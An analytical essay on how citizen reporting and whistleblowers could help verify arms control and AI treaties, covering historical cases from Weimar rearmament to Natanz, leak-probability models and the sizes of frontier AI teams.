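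Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017), in *Whistle-Blower Protection*, ran a laboratory experiment in which some participants played employees who could report a manager, and others played prosecutors who decided whether to investigate. When whistleblower protection was easy to obtain, employees made more true reports but also more false ones, because those about to lose their jobs could keep them by accusing the manager. The increase in false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent against wrongdoing. Stricter conditions for protection reduced the problem.

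The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention reflects a similar choice by putting the words "in good faith" in brackets. If a treaty protects everyone who makes an accusation, the inspectorate may have to investigate a great many false ones, but a technician who has seen one suspicious machine may keep quiet if the treaty protects only people who can prove what they say. A reasonable compromise would be to protect anyone who honestly describes what they saw, even if they misunderstood it.

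Fear may also matter less than it seems. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a study of survey data from more than 42,000 US government employees, in which moral concerns were a better predictor of reporting wrongdoing than fear of reprisal. But federal employees have legal protection and can usually report to another part of their own government. Fear could matter much more where the punishment is prison.

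Protection also cannot remove the other main reasons for staying silent. At least 47 per cent of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases faced social pressure not to report, and at least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act on what they said. An inspectorate could ease these doubts by publishing examples of reports that had led to inspections, as long as the details did not identify anyone.

### From employers to governments

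Almost all of this evidence comes from people who could ask the state to protect them from their employer. A bank employee can report fraud to a regulator, sue for unfair dismissal and expect the police to take a death threat seriously. When someone reports a breach of an arms control or AI agreement, the state might be the employer, or might have ordered a company to do secret work. It could withdraw legal protection, freeze an account containing a reward, or charge the whistleblower with an unrelated crime.

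Secrecy laws make the difference especially large. Beri and Baker's sample includes Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst who gave classified files to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, a contractor who sent a secret report on Russian hacking to a news website. Manning spent about seven years in custody, and a court sentenced Winner to more than five. Neither had reported a treaty violation to an authorised body, and a treaty could make such reports lawful. But their cases show how a democratic government may treat people who disclose its secrets without permission.

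The moral motive that recurs in the research may also be less reliable. Few employees would argue that their company had a right to steal from its customers or pour oil into the sea, but many would think their government had a right to prepare for an attack, or to keep up with a rival that might be cheating. An engineer who believes this could discover a secret project, understand that it breaks the treaty, and feel that keeping it secret is the honourable thing to do.

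## What happened when citizens exposed secret weapons work?

People have kept weapons programmes secret because they thought it honourable to do so. Melman's study included papers on two such programmes, the illegal arms industry of the Jewish underground in British-ruled Palestine and Germany's secret rearmament in the 1920s. Four later cases are better known because someone disclosed them: an anthrax leak in the Soviet Union, Israel's nuclear weapons, Soviet nerve agents, and an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Not all six cases involved a treaty violation, but in each one some people knew about weapons work that a government or an underground movement wanted to hide.

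### Illegal arms in Palestine

For about twenty years, the Haganah, the main Jewish underground army, made and smuggled weapons in defiance of British law. Its workshops employed from a handful of people to more than a hundred, and made small arms, grenades and mortars. Vining describes a hidden factory near Rehovot that made several million rounds of ammunition.

The British searched roads, ports and airports, and searched house to house during curfews. According to Melman, they found no more than 1 per cent of the illegal arms. One workshop he studied was inside a leather tannery that smelled so bad inspecting officers would not go in. Melman also heard that the underground's leaders knew of no proven British agent in their organisation.

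But Melman relied heavily on people who had run the operation, and they could not have known about informers they never caught. The historian Eldad Harouvi later studied thousands of documents, many of them British. According to a press article quoted by the Begin Center Diary (2011), he concluded that the British police had a senior and very reliable agent near the top of the Haganah. The agent reported on secret meetings attended by David Ben-Gurion, later Israel's first prime minister.

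The British were also reading the Haganah's coded radio messages, apparently from as early as 1939 (Rosenne, 2026, *British Intelligence Superiority in Palestine and Its Reliance on Breaking Haganah Ciphers*). In June 1946 they used this intelligence to raid 27 settlements, where they arrested about 2,700 people and found a large store of weapons. The Haganah usually got advance warning of such raids, but this time it had learned of only one of the planned searches.

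*British intelligence and the Jewish resistance movement in the Palestine mandate, 1945–46* (Wagner, 2008) gives a less flattering account. The British depended so much on information from the Jewish Agency, the Jewish community's leadership, that they did not understand the threat from the armed groups until one of them blew up the British headquarters in July 1946. Both accounts can be true, because very few British officials were allowed to see the decoded messages.

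The British also did not always try their hardest to disarm the Haganah. During the Second World War they cooperated with it against Germany and its allies (Stoil 2025, *Structures of Cooperation*). The 1 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what determined inspectors would find.

Fear, as well as public support, kept people silent. Underground groups killed dozens of Jews whom they accused of treason, informing or collaboration, according to the National Library of Israel's *When the Irgun Decided to Be Judge, Jury and Executioner*. The more radical Irgun announced its killings on posters, while the Haganah carried out its own quietly.

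One of the Irgun's victims was Kadia Mizrahi, who started as a cleaner for the British police and became an interpreter and warden. After receiving threats, she asked the police for protection, but they refused. In March 1947 masked men shot her in her bed. It is still unclear whether she had told the British anything.

Some people did inform when the underground factions quarrelled. In 1947 an anonymous caller led police to a three-storey workshop in Tel Aviv with lathes and parts for automatic weapons. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Rift Between Haganah and Irgun Leads to Discovery by Police* reported that many people assumed the caller belonged to a rival group and was taking revenge on the Haganah for foiling the group's plan to bomb a British headquarters.

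So Melman was right that the population protected the arms industry, but he exaggerated how silent it was. The case is also only loosely comparable to a treaty, because the British were foreign rulers enforcing their own law, and informing meant helping them against an independence movement. People might cooperate more with inspectors their country had freely invited in.

### Germany after Versailles

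Germany is a closer comparison because it had signed the Treaty of Versailles, which limited its army to 100,000 men and banned military aircraft. The army evaded these limits from the early 1920s, at first partly without the cabinet's knowledge and later with its growing support. It trained extra volunteers and worked with the Soviet Union on military aviation. Some weapons were hidden in hollow walls, and others were moved between stations as ordinary railway freight so that inspectors would not find them in a warehouse.

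Many people must have known about the illegal preparations. In *The Consensus on Defense and Weimar Prussia's Civil Service*, Bergien (2008) describes wide support for them among national and local officials. Some Germans opposed the preparations, but most people regarded helping the Allied inspectors as betrayal. Many thought the treaty unfair, especially since other European countries had not disarmed.

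Some journalists, including Emil Gumbel, who wrote the paper on Germany for Melman, published what they knew anyway. Gumbel and Jacob (1925) had written about the secret armaments for a German human rights organisation in *Deutschlands geheime Rüstungen?*, so Gumbel knew the subject well but was hardly a neutral witness.

The courts could treat such publications as treason. Tscheu (2026) follows four of the trials in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*. In 1922 a Bavarian court sentenced the journalist Felix Fechenbach to five years for telling a foreign news agency about illegal paramilitary groups. The same year, however, Germany's chief prosecutor argued that revealing an arms dump did little harm, whereas prosecuting someone for it would suggest that the government wanted to keep the dump secret.

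That changed in 1923, when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. The supreme court sentenced another journalist, Walter Oehme, to a year in prison for reporting on army recruitment and a secret plan for a border force. The judges held that the treaty bound the German state, not individual citizens, so exposing a violation was no defence. They said a citizen's highest duty was to the good of their own country. Even the liberal and social democratic press did not object to the verdict.

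Melman's duty to report was meant to remove this legal conflict. If German law had required citizens to report breaches, the judges could not so easily have convicted people for exposing them. But a parliament that supported rearmament probably would not have passed such a law, or might have repealed it in 1923.

Berthold Jacob, who had edited the 1925 book with Gumbel, tried to expose the army's extra volunteers after 80 soldiers drowned in a ferry accident that March. He wrote that many of the dead were not regular soldiers. The court found his claim false but still convicted him and his editor, Friedrich Küster, reasoning that even a false report could help the Allies accuse Germany. It also criticised them for not going to the German authorities first. Their lawyers replied that the defence ministry never responded to such complaints. Both men received nine-month sentences in 1928 but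 did not serve them because of an amnesty.

These prosecutions were less common than their fame suggests. Tscheu cites research showing that the supreme court convicted journalists of this kind of treason in only eleven cases, most of them involving communists. Prosecutors had to investigate every complaint, which led to hundreds of cases, but the Foreign Office often had them dropped because it feared that a public trial would confirm the reports. Tscheu also notes that ministry records describe many of the reports as inaccurate or exaggerated, which may be true, though the ministries had an obvious reason to say so.

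The Allies already knew about most of Germany's breaches and tolerated some of them. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* revealed the German army's secret dealings with the Soviet Union, including a plan to build aircraft factories there, according to a passage by the historian Frank McDonough in Far Outliers' *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (2024). The scandal brought down the German government two weeks later, but the Allies still withdrew their inspectors at the end of January 1927.

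The press also exposed part of a secret naval programme run by Captain Walther Lohmann. According to the CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, the German cabinet still managed to hide the programme's true purpose.

Carl von Ossietzky, editor of the weekly *Die Weltbühne*, fared much worse. In March 1929 the magazine published an article by Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer and journalist, accusing the army of secretly building an air force. The Foreign Office delayed the trial as long as it could, but in November 1931 the supreme court sentenced both men to 18 months in prison. Foreign newspapers pointed out that the verdict in effect confirmed the story.

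Kreiser escaped to France. Ossietzky went to prison in May 1932 and was released under an amnesty that December, but the Nazis arrested him two months later and sent him to concentration camps. He won the Nobel Peace Prize while in custody and died in 1938. The article did not stop the air force, which Hitler's government openly announced in 1935.

Germany had many disclosures, but they failed because most German politicians supported the violation and the Allied governments preferred good relations with Germany to a confrontation. Melman thought that the majorities in his 1958 poll could have frustrated this kind of secret rearmament. But people can favour disarmament in general and still excuse their own country's violations, especially when they feel threatened or cheated.

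### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of more than a million, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Thousands of residents knew about the deaths and the emergency vaccinations, but very few knew the real cause.

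That October, *Posev*, a magazine published in West Germany by Russian émigrés, reported a germ accident, and it published more details in January 1980. The reports relied on unnamed sources and greatly overstated the number of deaths. The US government asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980, and the Soviet government again blamed meat. Foreign investigators could not visit the laboratory, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

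Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had better evidence. They had examined the victims' bodies and kept tissue samples and notes, although the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records. The samples showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria rather than eaten them in bad meat. But the pathologists could not safely publish this while the Soviet state existed.

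In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues then visited the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak. Meselson had previously thought the Soviet account might be true.

The émigré reports alerted other governments but did not stop the weapons programme, which grew during the 1980s. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet biological institute, provided much more useful information after defecting to Britain in 1989, because he had worked inside the programme. The British and American governments used his account to press Moscow for access. Their experts visited several Soviet laboratories in January 1991, although their hosts hid much of the work.

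### Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona. Israel had not admitted having nuclear weapons, and American experts who visited the centre in the 1960s never found its underground plant for extracting plutonium. The *Sunday Times* reported that about 150 of the centre's 2,700 staff had access to that plant. Vanunu took nearly 60 photographs inside it and, after losing his job, gave them to the newspaper.

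The *Sunday Times* could not send anyone to Dimona, so it had nuclear scientists question Vanunu and study his pictures. They concluded that his account was credible and that Israel might have enough plutonium for 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outside estimates. Their review was a good check on Vanunu's knowledge, but it could not establish the size of the arsenal.

Before the story appeared, an Israeli agent persuaded Vanunu to travel from London to Rome, where other agents drugged him and took him to Israel. The newspaper published his evidence on 5 October 1986. An Israeli court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial, and he served 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, the government has restricted his travel and contact with foreigners.

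Israel had never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu did not expose a breach of it, and inspectors had no right to follow up his evidence. The Israeli government still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

Israel had an active press and competitive elections, but Vanunu went abroad to tell his story. Many Israelis saw nuclear weapons as protection against destruction and considered him a traitor. No colleague is known to have publicly backed him up. They may have agreed with the programme, but his treatment would also have frightened anyone who disagreed.

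### Vil Mirzayanov

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. His job included making sure foreign spies could not detect the institute's work from traces in the surrounding air and water. The institute and its partners had created a new family of extremely poisonous nerve agents, later known as Novichok, that inspectors might not recognise.

Mirzayanov objected that this work had continued while Soviet leaders were promising to give up chemical weapons. He first wrote about it in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991, with little effect. In September 1992, just after diplomats had finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, published a longer article in *Moscow News*. Mirzayanov also spoke to an American reporter.

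Security officers arrested Mirzayanov that October for revealing state secrets. Unlike Vanunu, he had some support from colleagues. Andrei Zheleznyakov, a researcher whom one of the nerve agents had severely injured in 1987, spoke publicly about his accident. Vladimir Uglev, who had helped to develop the nerve agents, threatened to publish their formulas if the case continued. After protests in Russia and abroad, prosecutors dropped the charges in March 1994, and Mirzayanov later moved to the United States.

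His treatment was mild by Soviet standards, and he probably could not have published the article five years earlier. But the disclosure had little effect on the treaty. Its general ban covered any poison intended as a weapon, but its list of specific chemicals did not include the new agents. Russia did not declare them, and the inspectors relied mostly on countries' declarations. Western governments knew about the agents but seem to have preferred not to discuss them openly.

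In 2018, attackers used a Novichok agent in the English city of Salisbury to try to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. The treaty's members agreed the following year to add these agents to the list, 27 years after Mirzayanov's article.

### Who revealed Natanz?

The disclosure of Iran's plant at Natanz had much faster results. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed the site at a news conference in Washington in August 2002. Inspectors were inside the plant six months later.

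The group credited its own sources in Iran, and it may have had some. But several journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence gave it the information. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis has argued that the US government already knew about Natanz and had told the International Atomic Energy Agency before the news conference. Both accounts could be true, since more than one government was watching Iran.

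If a foreign intelligence service did supply the information, Natanz is a poor example of citizens exposing their own government. The exile group would have helped the service publicise a secret without revealing how the service had learned it. The group also wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, so other countries needed to check its claims independently, whatever their source.

The plant's construction was not clearly a violation in itself, because the rules Iran then followed required it to declare a new plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material. But the agency's inspectors asked where Iran had tested its centrifuges, and they began to focus on a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric. Iran delayed their sampling and renovated the building, but in August 2003 they found traces of enriched uranium there. In October, Iran admitted that it had run undeclared tests.

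In November the agency reported that Iran had repeatedly failed, over a long period, to meet its obligations to declare nuclear material and activities. Iran also acknowledged that it had been developing centrifuges for 18 years. The agency's board formally found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions the next year. Exposure turned an exile group's claim into evidence that other governments could use, but it did not end the programme, and Iran continued enriching uranium.

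### When did disclosure make a difference?

| Case | Did a treaty forbid the work? | Who could inspect? | What happened next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestine | No, but British law did | British police and army | Some successful raids, but production continued |
| Germany | Yes | Allied inspectors, until January 1927 | Rearmament continued |
| Sverdlovsk | Yes | Nobody | Soviet denials until the 1990s |
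| Israel | No | Nobody | Israel neither confirmed nor denied it |
| Soviet nerve agents | Not yet | Treaty inspectors from 1997, mainly at declared sites | The agents stayed off the treaty's list until after 2018 |
| Natanz | Not clearly, though related work broke Iran's obligations | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspectors proved violations within 15 months |

Natanz is the only case in which inspectors quickly confirmed a treaty violation after a public disclosure. They had a right to enter nuclear sites, equipment that could find traces of past work, and the backing of governments that wanted an answer. The Allied inspectors in Germany had similar legal powers, but their governments were losing interest in using them. Inspectors therefore need a right of access in most cases, but it achieves little if the other parties would prefer not to know about a violation.

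The German and Israeli cases also suggest that public support can protect a violation even in a country with a fairly free press. Some people still spoke out, but public support for the secret work left them isolated and made it easier for the government to punish them. Both governments prosecuted people who revealed the work, so we can't tell how many of their silent colleagues agreed with it and how many were afraid.

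Rotblat expected that even undemocratic countries would have "many scientists with a social conscience" who were ready to report. The Soviet Union had some, but Pasechnik spoke only after he had left the country, and Mirzayanov and the Sverdlovsk pathologists spoke only when the Soviet state was collapsing or gone. Their evidence helped establish what had happened, but much of it came too late to warn other countries.

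### The programmes nobody exposed

We cannot estimate from these six cases how often secret weapons work comes to light, because a programme that stays secret never appears on such a list. South Africa's nuclear programme nearly stayed secret. The country built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Other governments had long suspected the programme, but no employee had publicly revealed it before President F. W. de Klerk announced it in 1993. If he had kept quiet, South Africa might still be known only as a country suspected of building a bomb.

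Successful reporting can be invisible too. An insider may tell a foreign government that never publishes the information, or a government may quietly close a project after learning that someone has talked. Other governments may decide not to cheat because they expect their own people to expose them, and they would have little reason to say so afterwards.

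## How many people must know of a violation before a report is likely?

The case for societal verification assumes that a serious violation involves enough people that at least one will report it. The number needed depends on how likely each person is to report it. If N people know about a violation, and each has the same probability p of reporting it whatever the others do, the chance that they all stay silent is (1 - p)^N. The chance of at least one report is therefore 1 - (1 - p)^N.

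Suppose p, the chance that any one person who knows of the violation will report it, is 1 per cent. If 300 people know, the chance of at least one report is about 95 per cent. If only 20 know, it is about 18 per cent. If p is 0.1 per cent, these figures fall to about 26 per cent and 2 per cent. For an even chance of a report, about 69 people must know if p is 1 per cent, and about 693 if it is 0.1 per cent.

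A reporting system could therefore work even if nearly everyone were loyal or frightened. But nobody has measured p for a treaty violation, and the formula leaves out most of what a cheating government would do to lower p.

### What the formula leaves out

Choosing loyal staff can sharply reduce the chance of a report. Suppose a project has 300 engineers, of whom 30 each independently have a 10 per cent chance of reporting and the other 270 would never report. The chance of at least one report is about 96 per cent. If vetting replaces 27 of those 30 with engineers who would never report, the project still has 300 engineers, but the chance of a report falls to about 27 per cent.

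Colleagues also influence each other, because they hear the same arguments and see what happens to anyone who speaks. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that all 300 come to believe the project is justified, perhaps because a rival has cheated, in which case nobody reports it. Otherwise, each person has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one report is only about 50 per cent, and adding another thousand people would not raise it above 50 per cent.

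N should include only people who know enough to recognise the violation. If a project employs 300 people but only 20 understand its purpose, the relevant probability of a report is 18 per cent, the figure for 20 people.

The chance of a report also grows with time. If p is 1 per cent a year, 20 people have a 63 per cent chance of producing a report within five years, but only about 10 per cent within six months. p can also change during a project. It may rise when someone leaves with a grievance and fall after the police arrest the first person to talk.

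### Grimes's estimate from real leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p from real cases. He wanted to know whether a large conspiracy, such as a faked Moon landing, could have stayed secret. His formula for the chance L that a leak has exposed a secret after t years is:

L = 1 - e^(-tφ), where φ = 1 - (1 - p)^N

Here p is each person's yearly chance of exposing the secret, deliberately or by accident. Grimes worked backwards from three American scandals, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out:

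- **PRISM**, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed. Grimes assumed 30,000 people and six years.
- **The Tuskegee study**, in which the Public Health Service left African-American men with syphilis untreated after penicillin became available. He assumed 6,700 people and 25 years.
- **The FBI's unreliable forensic tests**. He assumed 500 people and six years.

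The first two cases gave almost the same rate, about four in a million per person per year. The FBI case gave 245 in a million, about 60 times as much. Grimes used the lowest figure, 4.09 in a million, to make the assumption most favorable to keeping a conspiracy secret.

At that rate, 300 people would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of exposing a secret in ten years, and 20 people less than 0.1 per cent. Grimes calculated that 125 people could keep a secret for a century with at most a 5 per cent chance of exposure. If he is right, reports would almost never reveal a project of that size. At the FBI rate, however, 300 people would have about an even chance of exposing it in ten years.

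Readers soon found a mathematical mistake. One of them, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that Grimes had put a changing failure rate into a formula meant for a constant one. As conspirators died, the calculated probability that the secret had already come out fell, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the formula. The mistake had not affected his results for groups of constant size, including all those above.

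The data are a bigger problem. In the discussion nmrqip started, Martin Robbins objected that nobody could derive a general value of p from three cases when one differed so much from the others. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) adds that the cases were not alike. For example, the Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals, so it was hardly a secret in the usual sense.

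Hagen also criticised Grimes for counting whole agencies when far fewer people knew what was going on. Grimes did this deliberately to keep his estimate low, and the effect is large. Counting only the 28 FBI hair analysts instead of 500 staff raises the rate to about 0.4 per cent a year. The choice of whom to count also matters in Mordechai Vanunu's case, because he was 0.7 per cent of the people with access to the secret plant but only 0.04 per cent of the centre's staff.

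Grimes used only secrets that had been exposed, which biases his estimate upward. He acknowledged this possibility and thought his other assumptions more than made up for it, but nobody can check whether they do.

The three leakers had no treaty requiring them to report and no inspectorate to protect them. Having both might raise p well above Grimes's figure. But all three lived in an open society, and p could be lower in a country where suspected informers disappear.

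### How many people build a frontier model?

A company that openly develops a leading AI model still needs a fairly large team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and several colleagues, collects contributor counts from companies' announcements and papers. OpenAI listed 470 contributors to GPT-5, and the Chinese developers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 listed 199, 177 and 168. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names for the older GPT-4.

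The table applies the simple formula to some of these numbers. The last two columns use Grimes's lowest and highest yearly rates over two years, as in Melman's missile example.

| People who know | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | Grimes's lowest rate, two years | Grimes's highest rate, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, a small secret team | 18% | 2% | 0.02% | 1% |
| 168, as listed for Kimi K2 | 82% | 15% | 0.1% | 8% |
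| 470, as listed for GPT-5 | 99% | 38% | 0.4% | 21% |
| 20,000, Melman's lower estimate | Over 99% | Over 99% | 15% | Over 99% |

The bottom row makes Melman's system look more effective than it would have been, because many of his workers would not have known they were making a missile. Even so, a secret AI project would start with far fewer workers than the workforce that made Melman confident about detection.

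The contributor lists are only a rough guide to N. Baker and colleagues point out that they probably leave out data centre builders, suppliers and other people who might notice something. But a secret project would not need to turn its model into a polished product. In a 2025 interview, David Luan, who led an AI research lab at Amazon, estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

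The number of people able to do such work is larger but still limited. Scher estimated in June 2026 that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers were relevant to frontier AI development. The skill is also rare among technology workers. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, studied 403 consulting firms that offered machine-learning services. They estimated that about 1,100 of the firms' roughly 3.27 million employees had strong machine-learning research skills, with a plausible range of about 250 to 3,200.

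This figure is the pool a secret project could recruit from, not the number of people who would know about it. But a small pool makes recruitment risky. If a project approaches 60 researchers to hire 20, the other 40 may also learn enough to report it. If they do, and p is 1 per cent, the chance of a report rises from 18 to 45 per cent. People who turned the job down may also be more willing to talk than those who took it.

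Scher suggests that the authorities could also send out fake recruiters. A researcher who received an offer would then have a selfish reason to report it, because it might be a test.

### How many chips does research need?

A project that needs few chips also needs few people to buy, install and run them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had published detailed accounts of their training. It estimated the computing power that researchers had used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

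About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight Nvidia H100s, chips that researchers often use as a unit of computing capacity. One of these innovations was the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Its inventors used a machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100.

Eight H100s fit in one server, so a few people could run such experiments without a construction project or an unusual electricity bill. The draft treaty would require governments to declare any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. Its drafters think inspectors could probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one of 1,000 and expect difficulty with clusters of fewer than 100.

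Barnett's figures probably understate what a serious project would need. They leave out unpublished failed experiments, and often the larger tests that showed whether an idea worked at scale. They also cover only the initial stage of training. The hardware used for innovations was roughly doubling each year, and if that continued, the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But researchers short of chips would probably look for ideas they could test with fewer.

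Testing an idea is also much easier than training a frontier model with it. According to the draft treaty, 16 H100 chips would take about two years to reach the threshold for prohibited training. A small group could therefore make discoveries in secret, but would need many more chips to fully use those discoveries. Reports are more likely at that later stage, when the project has to involve more people.

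### What happens when AI systems do the research?

Automation could make N much smaller. With p at 1 per cent, the chance of a report would fall from 95 to 78 per cent if AI systems took over half the work of a 300-person project and its staff fell to 150. The chance would be 26 per cent with 30 people left and about 10 per cent with ten. An automated project might also finish sooner, leaving less time for anyone to have doubts.

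In the summer of 2025, AI systems could not replace a good research team on a demanding task. Schons and colleagues gave eight consulting firms a three-day assignment in machine-learning research and engineering. Five earned at least a conditional recommendation, and three of those scored above 90 per cent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 attempted the same task eight times each and never scored above 40 per cent.

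Those models are now well over a year old, and automating AI research has become a central business aim. In October 2026, Anthropic filed documents to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads them as describing a core plan of "closing the loop", in which AI systems improve their own successors. On this reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. The plan suggests that today's contributor lists may soon be a poor guide to how many people a secret project needs, although it is not a measure of how much of the research AI systems already do.

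Scher argues that most AI research now needs both human experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI systems are good enough. A government could then rely on a few trusted officials and a hidden data centre, rather than having to recruit from a small group of specialists whose absence colleagues might notice.

Some people would still have to know something about a violation. Baker and colleagues expect humans to remain as leaders, as builders and maintainers of data centres, and perhaps as overseers of the AI systems. Hiding a large data centre could involve more people. For example, building one under water might require help from one of the few companies that have done it before.

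However, an electrician who maintains a data centre may not know what its chips are computing, and so would have little to report under a ban on certain kinds of research. A rule that governments must declare every large group of AI chips is much easier to apply, because the electrician can tell the inspectorate where the chips are, and the inspectorate can check whether the government has declared them. Rules like this could bring builders, suppliers and maintenance staff back into N even if the researchers had gone. They would help least against a project that used a few chips bought before the treaty, or that secretly borrowed time on a declared data centre.

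AI systems might also report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A cheating government could remove this training or never include it. The people it needed to do this could also report it, but there might be only a handful of them. Melman thought that as few as six people could operate some hidden weapons. If six people each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be about 6 per cent.

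## How can true reports be told from false ones without exposing the reporter?

If only six people know about a hidden weapon and one of them reports it, the inspectorate has to pick that report out from the mistaken and malicious ones. If it then sends inspectors, the government will know that one of the six has probably talked.

Supporters of inspection by the people recognised the danger of false reports early on. Portnoy noted that Lewis Bohn and Johan Galtung had both mentioned the problem, but neither had tried to solve it. Rotblat compared false reports to hoax calls about bombs on aircraft, a nuisance he thought people were learning to deal with.

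Early proposals to protect the reporter mostly dealt with the reporting channel. Melman's test letters and Bohn's telephone offices might have kept a report secret on its way to the inspectorate, but they could not hide what the inspectorate did next.

### Many reports, few violations

Suppose an inspectorate receives 10,000 reports a year, of which ten describe real violations. Its staff put the reports through a series of checks. Each check passes 90 per cent of the true reports and rejects 95 per cent of the false ones.

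| | True reports left | False reports left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| After one check | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| After two checks | 8 | 25 | 24% |
| After three checks | 7 | 1 | 85% |

The first check is fairly accurate, yet 98 per cent of the reports that pass it are false, because false reports far outnumber true ones. Further checks remove more of the false reports but also reject some true ones. Each further check needs new evidence, such as a satellite image or a purchase record, because a second official who reads the same letter will probably make the same mistake as the first.

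A government that wanted to discredit the system could send in another 90,000 false reports. About 5,000 would then pass the first check instead of 500.

The inspectorate could also look for several reports about the same place. Honest mistakes will mostly be scattered around the country, while a real violation may prompt more than one person to write in. But a hostile government can plant matching reports, and adding up accusations of separate offences can mislead. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a court that combines accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one unspecified offence. In this model, witness reports can become almost worthless if the punishment is severe, because offenders act in ways that make it less likely that two witnesses have both seen offences than if what each saw were independent. An inspectorate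 should therefore look for agreement about one particular activity rather than treat several unrelated suspicions as proof.

The share of true reports can be much higher than one in a thousand. During an outbreak of avian influenza in early 2004, the World Health Organization (WHO) followed up 40 rumours in the Western Pacific and elsewhere in just over five weeks, and nine were true. Samaan, Patel and colleagues (2005), in *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1*, found that true rumours took an average of 2.7 days to confirm, while false ones took 9.3 days to rule out. By these averages, false rumours took up about 92 per cent of the total time spent on follow-up. Ruling out a secret laboratory could take far longer than ruling out a case of avian influenza.

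### Portnoy's and Rotblat's filters

Portnoy took his screening procedure from the European Commission on Human Rights, which decided whether complaints against governments should go further. From its founding in 1953 to 1970, the Commission received more than 4,600 applications. It rejected about 95 per cent without asking the government concerned for comment, and about 150 more after hearing its side. Only about 18 cases reached the European Court of Human Rights or the Committee of Ministers, a body of government representatives.

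These figures show that a small organisation can deal with most complaints without involving governments. But the commission also had to reject complaints on legal grounds, for example when the applicant had not first tried the national courts, so the figures are not evidence that it could recognise false ones. It also received fewer than 300 applications a year, far fewer than the number of tips the US Securities and Exchange Commission receives.

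In Portnoy's version, the authority would first pass reports about one country to a rival power, which would compare them with its own intelligence and drop most. If serious concerns remained, the accused government would have to explain itself, provide documents and, if necessary, allow an inspection. The government would face sanctions only if it could not clear itself or refused to correct a violation.

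The first step is the weakest. A rival's satellites are little help in checking reports about small laboratories, where citizens' reports would be most valuable. The rival might also leak the report or use it to find and recruit the person who wrote it. A citizen who writes to an international body would in effect be informing a foreign government, which would make it much harder to argue that reporting is different from spying.

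Rotblat suggested screening the people as well as their reports. He would have ignored anonymous reports, investigated each reporter's good faith before taking any action, and perhaps penalised deliberate lies. Leo Szilard's $1 million reward had a similar safeguard, since the recipient would have to return it if the information turned out to be wrong.

Inspectors can question a named person again, and people who have to give their names will think harder before inventing a story. But a cheating government would have a strong reason to steal a list of names. Rotblat's rule against anonymous reports would exclude frightened insiders as well as hoaxers. Penalties for false reports would do little to stop a hoax organised by a government, because the government could protect the people who took part. Rotblat said the problem needed more study.

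The Securities and Exchange Commission accepts anonymous tips, but an anonymous tipster who wants to claim a reward must have a lawyer, who knows who they are and can pass on questions. This seems a better starting point than Rotblat's rule. The inspectorate could treat an anonymous report as a lead and judge it by details it can check, such as an address, a delivery date or a machine's serial number. A photograph alone would not be enough now that convincing fakes are easy to make.

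### How the World Health Organization uses unofficial reports

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds 196 countries, require governments to tell WHO about outbreaks that might spread across borders. They also allow WHO to act on reports from other sources, such as doctors, charities and newspapers.

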